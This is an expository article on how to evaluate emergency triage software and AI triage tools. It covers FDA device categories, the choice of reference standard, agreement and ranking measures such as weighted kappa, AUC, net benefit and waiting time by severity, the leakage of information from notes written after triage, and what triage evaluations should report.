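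The triage category is section 892.2080 of the federal device regulations, "radiological computer aided triage and notification software". This software analyses scans and notifies a clinician that a scan is ready to review if it detects a possible urgent finding. It is not allowed to mark the location of the finding on the original image or remove any scan from the reading queue. Doctors still read every scan as usual, so patients the software misses should get the same care as before, though perhaps later than flagged patients.

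Three other categories cover software that helps the reader interpret the image. Section 892.2070 covers software that marks possible abnormalities, but its definition excludes triage and recommending a diagnosis. Section 892.2060 covers software that helps the reader judge whether a lesion looks like cancer, and section 892.2090 covers software that both finds and characterises disease.

The FDA asks for different evidence for triage software than for detection and diagnosis software. The maker of a triage device has to show "effective triage", and the example in the regulation is a shorter time until clinicians review the prioritised images. The maker must also report how the software performs by itself, with enough cases from important groups of patients to estimate its performance in each. Makers of detection and diagnosis software have to show that the people who read the images do better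 with the software than without it, on measures such as sensitivity and specificity.

The first triage device was Viz.ai's ContaCT, which the FDA authorised in February 2018. It examines scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blocked large artery and sends an alert to a stroke specialist's phone. According to the FDA's decision summary, the company tested it on 300 scans, with neuroradiologists' readings as the reference standard. Sensitivity was about 88% and specificity about 90%. The company also found that the software's alert reached a specialist after about 7 minutes on average, compared with about 59 minutes in ordinary care.

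Both results were necessary, because an accurate alert that took an hour would be useless and clinicians would soon ignore a fast one that was usually wrong. Even at this accuracy, more than half of the alerts can be wrong. If 100 of every 1,000 scanned patients had a blocked artery, the software would find 88 of them and raise about 94 false alarms.

ContaCT is the clearest example of a triage tool that researchers can judge largely by diagnostic accuracy. It looks for one condition, the treatment is urgent, and it is clear which specialist to notify. But it affects the queue of scans, after staff have already triaged the patients and decided to scan them. The regulation doesn't require the maker to measure the effect on other waiting patients. It also covers only software that analyzes images, which excludes tools that rank arriving patients by their vital signs and the nurse's notes.

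### Matching the test to the use

An accurate diagnosis is some help in all four uses below, but it proves the main claim in none of them without further evidence.

| Use | Claim that a test must support | What diagnostic accuracy contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Queue order | Patients whom waiting would harm most are seen sooner, and the gain outweighs the harm of longer waits for others. | Little by itself, since patients with the same diagnosis can differ in urgency. |
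| Single-condition alert | Among the patients on whom staff will use it, the tool finds the condition early enough to speed up treatment, with few enough false alarms for staff to keep responding. | Most of the evidence, as long as it covers that condition and those patients. The timing needs its own test. |
| Second opinion | Doctors who use the tool miss fewer diagnoses, especially dangerous ones, than doctors who don't. | A reason to run the trial. The result depends on what doctors do with the advice. |
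| Disposition | Patients whom the tool would send home can safely go, and those it would admit need hospital care. | Part of the evidence. Severity, other illnesses and help at home also matter. |

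## What counts as a correct priority?

To test whether a tool puts patients in the right order, researchers need to know how urgent each patient was on arrival, but nobody can observe that. Directly measuring the harm from waiting would mean comparing the same patient's outcomes after seeing a doctor at noon and at two o'clock, and only one of those happens. A trial could compare similar groups with shorter and longer waits, but Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues (2019), in *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, knew of no controlled trial of how triage affects patients' outcomes.

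Researchers score triage against stand-ins for urgency. Of the 66 studies that Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed, 47 used admission to hospital, 27 the length of the emergency visit, 14 the resources the patient used, 13 admission to intensive care, 12 death in the emergency department, 9 expert opinion, and 8 used cost. Most studies used more than one.

### One patient, three verdicts

In a hypothetical case, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin comes in with a sore wrist after a fall. The nurse expects her to need only an X-ray and assigns level 4. An AI tool whose output staff can't see takes account of her medication, predicts that she will also need blood tests, and assigns level 3. Two hours later, she becomes confused in the waiting room because her blood sugar is very low. A doctor injects concentrated dextrose, a sugar, into a vein. She recovers within minutes and goes home that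 evening.

The table shows the tool's answer scored in three ways. The second row follows *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), which treated that injection as a sign that a patient belonged at level 2.

| Reference standard | Correct level for this patient | Verdict on the tool's level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's recorded level | 4 | Overtriage |
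| Critical treatment in the department | 2 | Undertriage |
| Intensive care or death within 24 hours | 3, 4 or 5 | Correct |

In a study of patients like her, the tool would appear to raise priorities needlessly, miss emergencies or make no mistakes, depending on which of the three reference standards was used. None of them establishes how urgent her case really was. Her blood sugar may already have been low when she arrived, and may have caused the fall, or it may have dropped because she spent two hours without food.

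### Standards based on someone's judgement

The nurse's recorded level is the easiest standard to obtain, because almost every patient's record contains one. It also reflects signs that are seldom recorded, such as how pale or distressed the patient looked, and the nurse chose it using only the information available on arrival. But this standard treats the nurse as always right. A tool is marked wrong whenever it corrects a nurse's mistake, so the results favour tools that imitate nurses.

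A model trained on nurses' triage levels also learns any error it can predict from the record. Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely to be undertriaged than white patients, after adjusting for other differences. Patients who took insulin or sulfonylureas (tablets that lower blood sugar) were 30% more likely to be undertriaged than patients who didn't. A model that matched those nurses' levels perfectly would reproduce both gaps, and testing it against more of their levels would count the errors as correct. Random errors do less damage because a model can't predict them and they tend to cancel out in training.

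*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows how misleading the resulting score can be. If 90% of the human labels are right, a tool that is always right scores 90%. A tool that is right only 80% of the time can also score 90%, if it copies every wrong label and makes its own mistakes on another 10% of cases.

A panel of experts can correct some of the nurse's errors. *Over-triage occurs when considering the patient's pain*, a study of the Korean triage scale, considers expert opinion a better standard than outcomes because experts can judge urgency itself. It also notes that their opinions are inconsistent. *Reliability and validity of triage systems in paediatric emergency care* (van Veen and Moll, 2009) adds that these judgements depend heavily on the expert's experience and the hospital's protocols.

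A panel's bias depends on what its members read. If they see only the triage notes, they miss what the nurse could see, and may make the same mistakes as a tool given the same notes. If they read the whole record, they know how the case ended, and a danger that emerged later can seem obvious from the start. This makes nurses and tools appear to undertriage more than they did.

Adding more experts doesn't guarantee a better test. Resnick and colleagues considered tasks that have a true answer nobody can check, and where a mistake does equal harm in obvious and borderline cases. They proved that a single rater can rank two tools correctly while a three-person panel ranks them incorrectly.

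### Standards based on what happened next

Life-saving treatment soon after arrival is probably the outcome measure closest to urgency, because it identifies patients for whom minutes mattered. But it misses patients who urgently need other treatment, such as a health worker with a needle-stick injury. A tool that gives these patients higher priority appears to overtriage by this measure.

This standard also depends on how quickly staff acted, so a delay in treatment can hide a triage mistake. Sax and colleagues counted life-saving treatment in their most critical category only if it came within an hour of arrival. If a nurse assigns level 2 to a patient who needs a ventilator, the patient counts as undertriaged if staff start ventilation after 50 minutes, but can count as correctly triaged if they start after 70.

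Prompt care can also make an urgent patient look non-urgent in hindsight. Suppose the nurse had noticed that the woman with the sore wrist took insulin, moved her up to level 2, checked her blood sugar with a finger-prick and given her fruit juice before she became confused. She would then have had her X-ray and gone home. The X-ray would have been the only resource she used, because bedside tests and juice don't count, so level 2 would have been overtriage under the rules of Sax and colleagues. Sax and colleagues suggest assigning level 2 to patients at risk of low blood sugar, so that staff can check and feed them earlier. If hospitals followed that advice and it worked, the measured rate of overtriage could rise.

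*Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, a Hong Kong study, also warns in general terms that admission, intensive care and death can depend on what happens after triage. Judging triage by these outcomes is biased against nurses and tools that identify patients early enough to prevent the outcome.

Admission to intensive care and death are easy to find in records, and they capture how ill patients became. But many urgent patients need neither. Kongensgaard, Fløjstrup and colleagues (2022), in *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, compared a Danish triage scale with several outcomes in almost 500,000 emergency visits. Among patients with a recorded level, the top two levels included:

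- 79% of those who entered intensive care within 24 hours
- 69% of those who died by the end of the next day
- 48% of those with a stroke, acute coronary syndrome, bleeding ulcer or perforated gut
- 30% of those who had surgery within 48 hours.

The scale could therefore look good or poor depending on which figure the researchers reported. The last figure does not necessarily show that the scale failed, since some operations can safely wait until the next day.

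Seeing patients sooner also can't prevent some severe outcomes, such as the deaths of the Bonn patients who died of liver coma many days after triage. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three triage systems. In-hospital mortality at the least urgent level was 12.4% for the Netherlands Triage Standard, 6.3% for Manchester and 0.8% for the Emergency Severity Index (ESI). The original researchers suggested that the ESI carried a lower risk of undertriage. That may be true, but the mortality figures alone can't establish it, because some of those who died may have had illnesses that no emergency treatment could change.

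Scoring a triage tool by deaths makes it appear to undertriage patients who would die however quickly they were seen. Training a tool to predict deaths is worse, because it could learn to put a man dying of cancer ahead of a woman with an ectopic pregnancy, who is likely to survive because surgeons can operate in time.

Hospital admission indicates a need for further care and is common enough to give precise results. It misses patients who arrive close to death, recover and go home. It also counts people who don't need urgent care, such as a frail man who can't manage alone with a broken arm, so it favours tools that give older and frailer patients a higher priority. Admission also varies with local practice. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency doctors differed up to twofold in how often they admitted patients and how many resources they used.

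Resource use is a fair test of whether a nurse following the ESI correctly predicted a stable patient's needs, but it measures the work a patient involves rather than the harm from waiting. It can also be circular. Sax and colleagues suggest that a high triage level may itself lead doctors to order more tests. Those tests would then make the level look right, so this standard would favour whatever level the nurse assigned.

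Some researchers combine several signs of urgency. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care*, a study of almost 300,000 visits, used a three-category standard designed by an expert panel, on the grounds that no single measure perfectly separates urgent patients from the rest. A combination misses fewer kinds of emergency but still relies on hindsight. Van Veen and colleagues, who built the reference standard for the Dutch study of children, acknowledge that information from the end of a visit may not reflect how urgently the child needed care on arrival.

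### How accurate existing triage is

Zachariasse and colleagues found that established triage systems worked reasonably well but inconsistently. When they counted the top two levels as urgent, sensitivity for intensive care admission ranged from 58% to 88% in adults and from 71% to 93% in children. The studies differed too much to pool, and two-thirds had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The researchers found no reason to prefer any one of the Canadian scale, the ESI and Manchester.

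A later review did pool results, for the ESI alone. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, covered 27 studies of 510,777 adults:

| Reference standard | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death soon after triage | 82% (72–89%) | 71% (61–79%) |
| Admission to intensive care | 82% (65–91%) | 82% (72–89%) |

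If 10 of every 1,000 patients died soon after triage, the scale would give high priority to about 8 of them and about 290 of the other patients. Wandl and colleagues point out that relying on the ESI alone would miss about one critically ill patient in five, which would be unacceptable if nobody checked patients again after triage. They consider the scale reasonably good for its real purpose of sorting many people quickly on limited information.

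The scale works less well for the oldest patients. In *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) examined 418,025 visits to one American hospital. The outcome was death in the hospital or intensive care within 24 hours. The AUC was 0.82 for patients aged 18 to 64 and 0.75 for those aged 80 and over. The AUC is the chance that triage ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it, counting ties as half. At the same triage levels, patients aged 80 and over had about twice the risk of younger adults. Some of that extra risk may come from deaths that faster care would not have prevented.

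### Five million American visits

Sax and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, covering 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency doctors and three emergency nurses wrote rules that use each visit's electronic record to grade what happened to the patient from 1 (most critical) to 4. Grade 1 covers events such as invasive ventilation or a blood transfusion within an hour of arrival. Grade 2 includes later life-saving treatment, certain critical drugs and breathing support through a mask.

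| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriage if the patient had | Overtriage if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Fewer than two types of resource and no grade 1 or 2 event |
| 2 | A grade 1 event | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | A grade 1 or 2 event | Fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | Any graded event, more than one type of resource, or admission | No resources |
| 5 | Any graded event, any resource, or admission | – |

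By these rules, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%, so about a third of all visits received the wrong level. The undertriage rate is low partly because critical events are rare. Among patients who had a grade 1 or 2 event, nurses placed only 65.9% at level 1 or 2. They assigned level 4 to some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving treatment.

Many of the errors were minor. The researchers classed 1.1% of visits as "meaningful" undertriage and 7.0% as meaningful overtriage, so about 8% of visits had a meaningful error, compared with a third that had any error. Nurses undertriaged 61% of patients who had a grade 1 event, but they put about three-quarters of those undertriaged patients at level 2, where a doctor should still see them very soon.

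The reported overtriage rate is probably an overestimate, because the records didn't consistently show specialist consultations or simple procedures and the rules left them out. A patient with a cut that needs only stitches belongs at level 4 under the ESI, since stitching counts as a resource. Under the study's rules, the same patient used no resources, so level 4 counted as overtriage. The health worker with a needle-stick injury might have only one set of blood tests and some tablets, and would also count as overtriaged at level 2.

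The rules also score nurses' decisions using events the nurses could not have known about. Half of the level 3 patients who counted as undertriaged because of a critical drug had received concentrated dextrose for low blood sugar, which in some of them may have developed after triage. When clinicians checked 200 records without seeing how the rules had classified them, they agreed with the rules 96% of the time. That is good evidence that the rules work as the researchers intended, but the clinicians came from the same team and were also reviewing completed visits.

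The study tested version 4 of the ESI. A correction, *Clarification of Version Index Used in Study* (2024), specified the version without changing the results. Eleven days after the study was published, the Emergency Nurses Association released a fifth edition of the handbook, and the study's results can't be assumed to hold for that edition. In its announcement, *Revisions focus on enhanced use of algorithm to avoid misinterpretations* (2023), the association acknowledged that triage accuracy varies widely.

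A follow-up study, *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), applied the approach to children. According to MDedge's *How Common Is Pediatric Emergency Mistriage?*, the study covered more than a million visits and found that nurses had triaged 34.1% correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. The study's definitions differ from those for adults, so its rates are not directly comparable with the adult rates.

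### Agreement between nurses and the highest possible score

Nurses can agree with one another and still assign the wrong priority. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool* (Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues, 2015), 69 trained nurses in four Swiss hospitals rated 30 written cases from the ESI handbook. Their agreement with one another was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 59.6% of their answers matched the handbook. The agreement measure gives partial credit for close ratings, so it can be high even when nurses often differ by one level. Most nurses (78%) felt confident about their answers.

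These nurses undertriaged about twice as often as they overtriaged, the reverse of the pattern in California. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, a small study of patients with heart and lung complaints, found even less undertriage with the same scale:

| Study | Reference standard for the ESI | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordi and colleagues, 30 written cases | Handbook answer | 26.8% | 13.6% |
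| Sax and colleagues, 5.3 million visits | Treatment and resources used | 3.3% | 28.9% |
| *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale*, 145 patients | Admission to a critical care unit | 1.3% | 65.5% |

The reference standard explains only part of the difference, because the mix of cases also differed. A fifth of the written cases belonged at level 1, where undertriage is the only possible error, while nurses in California assigned level 1 to 0.6% of visits.

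Agreement tends to be lower on real patients than on written cases. In studies of children that van Veen and Moll reviewed, weighted kappa for the ESI was at least 0.84 on written cases but 0.59 when nurses triaged the same real patients. For the Manchester system, it was 0.83 on written cases and 0.65 on real patients.

Disagreement among nurses limits how well any tool can score against the levels they assign. Suppose that, for patients with a certain set of symptoms, 70% of nurses would choose level 3 and 30% would choose level 2. A tool does best by always answering level 3, which matches a randomly chosen nurse 70% of the time. Two randomly chosen nurses agree in only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of cases.

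The same reasoning gives a range for the highest score a tool can expect. For one kind of patient, that score is p, the share of nurses who choose the most popular level. Let A be the chance that two nurses agree, which is the sum of the squares of the shares choosing each level. A is at most p, because no share is larger than p and the shares add up to 1, and at least p², because p² is one of the squares. Therefore p lies between A and the square root of A, and the same limits hold for the average over all patients. If two nurses agree on 64% of patients, the highest score a tool can expect is between 64% and 80%.

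This assumes that the nurses judge independently, that the tool has the same information they do, and that its input doesn't identify the nurse who assigned the level. A tool that can't see the patient may have a lower limit.

A model can therefore agree with human raters more than they agree with each other, although researchers often treat agreement between raters as a ceiling on model performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two inconsistent raters and a model trained on their labels. The model's kappa with the raters averaged about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the raters. The model's agreement with the raters fell below their agreement with each other when it lacked enough of the information they had used.

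A tool can also score highest without being the safest. One of the Swiss cases described a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever, whom the handbook places at level 1. Only one of the 69 nurses chose that level. If those nurses' answers were the reference standard, a tool would score best by making the same mistake as most of them. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, an evaluation of an AI tool, reduces this risk by scoring the tool against patients' outcomes as well as a consensus of expert nurses. It treats both as imperfect proxies.

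## Which measures show how well a tool orders a queue?

The most direct measure is how long patients at each level of severity wait. Most studies can't report it because they test tools on old records from queues the tool didn't order. Instead they report how often a tool agrees with a five-level scale, or how well it separates critical patients from the rest, but a tool can score well on either measure and still leave a critical patient waiting.

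### Exact agreement and accuracy

*Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital* (Cairós-Ventura, Novo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2019) compared the levels that triage nurses gave 240 patients with levels set by two doctors, who had all the information from each visit. If the doctors differed by one level, the study used the more urgent one.

| Doctors' level | Patients | Nurse one level too high | Nurse agreed | Nurse one level too low |
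|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| 4 | 110 | 22 | 77 | 11 |
| 5 | 57 | 42 | 15 | 0 |

Exact agreement is the share of patients whose two levels match, here 132 / 240 = 55%. The nurses placed 72 patients one level too high and 36 one level too low. Exact agreement does not reflect the size or direction of an error, so it would still be 55% if some of those patients had been misplaced by three levels.

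When urgent patients are rare, a tool can miss them and still have high accuracy, as in the invented queue of twenty. If levels 1 and 2 count as urgent, the Spanish nurses found 8 of the 9 urgent patients and wrongly labelled 8 others urgent, so they were 96% accurate. A tool that called nobody urgent would miss all 9 and also be 96% accurate.

An overall undertriage rate can hide the same failure. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompted language model on 10,030 emergency cases. The model matched the reference level in 57.5% of cases and undertriaged 13.1%. It undertriaged 67.1% of the patients whose reference level was 1, nearly always by one level.

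The researchers also report an "acceptable accuracy" of 86.1%, which allows for caution by counting a level one step too urgent as correct. A tool can score fairly high on this measure without ranking patients at all. If a tool had assigned level 3 to every patient in the Spanish study, the queue would have stayed in order of arrival, yet the tool's acceptable accuracy would have been 72.5%, with exact agreement of 27%.

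Scores also depend on the proportion of critical patients in the test set. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* used a 2026 set of 425 simulated conversations, of which 85 (20%) were at level 1, compared with 0.6% of visits in the large Californian study. A balanced set provides enough level 1 cases to estimate sensitivity, but other figures from it don't apply to a real department. If a tool detects 90% of level 1 patients and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, the share of its flags that are correct falls from 69% in a set with 20% at level 1 to 5% in a department with 0.6%.

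### Weighted kappa

Weighted kappa takes account of chance agreement and of the size of each error:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the quadratic version, disagreement is the average squared difference between the two levels, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. Expected disagreement is the average we would get by shuffling one set of levels at random among the patients. For the Spanish table, observed disagreement is 0.45 and expected disagreement is 1.36, which gives a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.67.

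Without weights, the same table gives a kappa of 0.30. Cairós-Ventura and colleagues used their own weights and reported 0.88, which they call very good. Their weights give 99% of full credit for confusing levels 4 and 5, 95% for levels 3 and 4, 85% for levels 2 and 3, and none for levels 1 and 2. Since 99 of the 108 errors were among levels 3 to 5, these weights remove most of the disagreement from the score.

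Van der Wulp and van Stel (2009) found that weights based on the severity of mistriage instead lowered the reported reliability (*Adjusting weighted kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*). A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers publish its weights.

Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, argues that weighted kappa usually makes triage look too reliable because it penalises one-level errors lightly and penalises heavily only confusion between the extreme levels, which have few patients. A one-level error can matter a great deal, for example if it moves a patient from level 2 to level 3 and adds an hour to the wait.

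Weighted kappa also penalizes undertriage and overtriage equally. If the nurses' triage levels in the Spanish study are used as the reference standard and the doctors' levels are tested against them, instead of the reverse, undertriage doubles from 15% to 30% and sensitivity for urgent patients falls from 89% to 50%, but exact agreement and all the kappas stay the same.

### AUC and the number of free beds

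Some tools give each patient a score instead of a level. The AUC then compares every critical patient with every non-critical one:

AUC = (pairs in the right order + half the tied pairs) / all such pairs

Suppose ten patients are waiting and two are critical, which makes 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one critical and one non-critical patient. Tool X ranks the critical patients 1st and 6th. The first is ahead of all eight non-critical patients and the second is ahead of four, so 12 pairs are in the right order. Tool Y ranks the critical patients 3rd and 4th. Each is ahead of six non-critical patients, which again makes 12. Both tools have an AUC of 12 / 16 = 0.75.

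The department now takes as many patients as it has beds free, in the order the tool gives.

| Beds free immediately | Critical patients who get one with X | Critical patients who get one with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

With two beds, X catches one of the two critical patients and Y catches neither. With four beds, X still catches only one, while Y catches both. Which tool is better depends on the department's capacity, which the AUC doesn't take into account.

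When one doctor sees a fixed list of patients in turn and spends the same time on each, tools with the same AUC always give critical patients the same average wait. If ten patients take 15 minutes each, the two critical patients wait 0 and 75 minutes with X, and 30 and 45 minutes with Y, an average of 37.5 minutes either way. But if one of them has stopped breathing, 30 minutes is too long, and only X could get that patient seen in time. If both can safely wait 45 minutes but not 75, Y is better.

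Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of digital triage. They pooled four studies of critical illness or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. They conclude that such figures don't establish that a tool is better than ordinary triage at the cut-offs a hospital would use, and that many studies report too little about those cut-offs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, write that no AUC is high enough by itself to make a model useful.

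Some researchers call the AUC misleading when the outcome is rare and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots the share of flagged patients who are critical against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, because the precision-recall area changes with how common the outcome is and ignores patients whom the tool correctly leaves unflagged. For a queue, both areas share the weakness of averaging over many cut-offs, most of which the department will never use.

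### Sensitivity at a fixed share flagged

A department that can see about a fifth of its patients promptly needs to know how many of the critical ones are in that fifth:

sensitivity at share q = critical patients in the top q of the ranking / all critical patients

For the ten patients above, sensitivity at 20% is 50% for X and 0% for Y. At 40%, it is 50% for X and 100% for Y. Of the measures that need only stored records, this one comes closest to the decision the department has to make.

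Counting the critical patients a tool ranks in the top fifth of the queue ignores the order within that group, so a critical patient at the bottom of the top fifth counts as much as one at the top. This measure also assumes the tool can compare everyone in the test set. In a real department, patients arrive one at a time, so staff have to fix a cut-off score in advance. If later patients are sicker, or the tool's scores drift upwards, the cut-off that flagged 20% in the test may flag 35%.

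### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Of the patients it gives a 5% chance of being critical, about 5% should turn out to be critical. Researchers check this by plotting observed frequencies against predicted ones. More simply, they can divide the number of critical patients by the sum of the predicted probabilities. A result above 1 means the model underestimates risk on average.

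Good calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. If 2% of patients are critical, a model that gives everyone a probability of 2% is calibrated but doesn't put anyone ahead of anyone else.

A poorly calibrated tool can still rank patients well. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every probability by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged. It also leaves the queue unchanged if staff use the scores only to rank patients. Calibration matters when someone sets a cut-off or multiplies the probabilities by the harm of waiting. It also matters when the error differs between groups. A model that underestimates risk in older patients will move them down the queue, even if it overestimates risk in younger patients enough to make the average correct.

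Using a calibrated model can still harm patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a prediction changes care in a way that makes the prediction come true. For example, if staff treat patients less promptly because a model predicts they will die anyway, more of those patients may die, and the model will look accurate.

### Net benefit

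Net benefit puts a price on false alarms. It uses the threshold for acting described earlier, here called t:

net benefit = (true positives / all patients) − (false positives / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 10%, one true positive is worth nine false positives, so the last factor is 1/9. In the Dutch study of children, triage correctly gave high priority to 33 of every 1,000 and wrongly gave it to 199. Its net benefit at that threshold is 0.033 − 0.199 / 9 = 0.011, equivalent to finding 11 urgent children in every 1,000 with no false positives.

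A tool's net benefit is usually compared with that of flagging nobody, which is zero, and that of flagging everybody. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a tool beats flagging nobody if the share of flagged patients who are truly urgent is above the threshold, and beats flagging everybody if the share of unflagged patients who are urgent is below it. Among the Dutch children, those shares were 14% and 2.5%, so triage was better than both alternatives if finding one urgent child was worth between about 6 and 39 false alarms.

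Van Calster and colleagues show that accuracy and kappa can fall when a model improves. Their example model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is cancer, and it underestimated the risk among 894 women. After the researchers corrected the probabilities, accuracy at a 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, and kappa fell from 0.59 to 0.39. The corrected model missed fewer cancers but put more women with benign tumours above the threshold. Net benefit, which counts a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, stayed at 0.44.

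However, net benefit assumes that everyone the tool flags can get prompt care. At thresholds below 2.5%, it would favour flagging every Dutch child, which leaves the queue in the same order as flagging none. Van Calster and colleagues acknowledge that limited resources can complicate the choice of threshold. In a crowded department, net benefit is therefore useful only alongside a measure that accounts for capacity.

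### Waiting time by severity

The average wait for one level of severity is easy to define:

average wait at severity s = total minutes waited by patients of severity s / number of those patients

The average wait should be reported with another measure, because it was the same for X and Y. The 90th percentile wait, or the share of patients who waited longer than the limit for their level, would show the critical patient who waited 75 minutes.

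Severity here has to come from a reference standard, not from the tool. Otherwise a tool can improve its figures by moving level 2 patients down to level 3. The average wait at level 2 then falls because fewer people compete for those places, while the patients who most needed them wait longer and count as level 3. Patients who give up and leave need a separate count because they may have no recorded time with a doctor, which would leave them out of the average.

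Waiting times depend on staffing and on how many people arrive, so comparing them between two hospitals reveals little about which has the better tool. A fairer comparison is to simulate the queue with the same arrivals, once with each tool ordering the patients. The simulation doesn't show whether staff would follow the tool.

### Pricing undertriage above overtriage

A penalty can treat the two directions of error differently. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRS-Triage*, use one that adds up as follows for each patient:

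- for undertriage, a × the number of levels too low
- for overtriage, b × the number of levels too high, with a larger than b
- for the correct level, zero.

If a is 3 and b is 1, the nurses in the Spanish study have an average penalty of 0.75. Swapping the two sets of levels raises the penalty to 1.05 but leaves kappa unchanged.

Qiang and colleagues trained their model with several ratios of a to b and tested it on records from an American emergency department:

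| Ratio of a to b | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 2 | 10.8% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 9.6% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 18.5% |

They consider 3 a practical compromise. But moving from 3 to 5 adds only about two cases of overtriage for each case of undertriage it prevents. Anyone who thinks undertriage is three times as bad should therefore prefer 5 to 3, if the errors are of similar size.

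This penalty is also the same for a drop from level 1 to level 2 as for a drop from level 4 to level 5. The Spanish weights penalize those two errors differently, but they penalize over-triage and under-triage equally. A table of penalties with one entry for each combination of correct and assigned level can account for both the levels involved and the direction of the error.

Researchers often fill in that table themselves. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026) describes a "safety-weighted" score that gives 65% of the weight to exact agreement, 25% to agreement that also accepts one level of overtriage, and 10% to sensitivity for level 1. Few emergency doctors would call a tool safe if it missed every level 1 patient, but under this scoring it could recover nearly all the lost points by raising its exact agreement on other patients by 11 to 15 percentage points.

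The choice is medical and ethical. It belongs to the people responsible for the whole queue, who should consult clinicians and patients and decide before seeing any tool's results. They may not agree on one number. In discussions of Van Calster and colleagues' ovarian cancer model with clinicians from several countries, reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, equivalent to accepting from 19 down to 1.5 false alarms per cancer found. Researchers can therefore report results for a range of weights, as *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (2026) does for a tool that looks for possible HIV infection.

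### Notes written after triage

Even a well-chosen measure gives the wrong answer if the tool is given information that didn't exist at triage. *From Triage to Discharge* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, August 2026), a survey of 46 papers on language processing in emergency departments, found that evaluations of triage typically use notes or records completed later in the visit. Most also treat the five levels as unordered categories, so mistaking level 1 for level 5 counts as no worse than mistaking it for level 2. Only five of the 46 papers were about triage.

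The survey recommends weighted kappa or rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings match. Both account for the order of the triage levels, but they penalize undertriage and overtriage equally.

Notes written after triage inflate a tool's scores because they include what other staff found and did later. Suppose a woman arrives at 14:05 with abdominal pain and dizziness. By 15:00, her record mentions a positive pregnancy test, blood in the abdomen and a call to the surgeons. A model given the whole record will easily rank her as high priority, but the nurse had to decide at 14:05 without that information.

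Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients are critical. A tool would recognise 12 of them from the information available at triage, and another 6 only from later notes. Its sensitivity would be 90% if tested on complete records, but 60% at triage. Comparing the tool with nurses would also be unfair, since they never saw the later notes.

Removing test results isn't always enough to hide the answer from a tool. A blank space for a lactate result can show that a doctor ordered the test and was worried about sepsis. Depending on the reference standard, a final diagnosis, a transfer to intensive care or the nurse's own triage level can also reveal the answer.

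Researchers can avoid the problem by using only entries time-stamped before the triage decision. Qiang and colleagues limited their model to demographics, means of arrival, main complaint and first vital signs, with pain scores where available. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* compares two conditions. In one, the model gets the complete structured record at once. In the other, which is much closer to triage, it reads a nurse-patient conversation bit by bit and has to assign a level at each stage.

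### What a triage evaluation should report

Heerschap and colleagues note that there is no unified standard for evaluating AI triage in emergency departments. General guidelines cover parts of the evaluation. The 2024 TRIPOD+AI checklist specifies what studies of prediction models should report, and *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides a tool for judging such studies' quality and risk of bias. Van Calster and colleagues recommend four essentials for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome: the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

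Those four don't show what happens in a queue. At a minimum, a triage evaluation should report:

- **Timing.** What the tool is for, when it gives its answer, and which information existed by then.
- **Reference standard.** How the researchers chose the correct levels, and how many patients were at each one.
- **The full table of levels.** With the tool's levels set against the correct ones, readers can calculate any agreement measure themselves.
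- **Both kinds of error.** Undertriage and overtriage separately, with undertriage also given as a share of the truly urgent patients.
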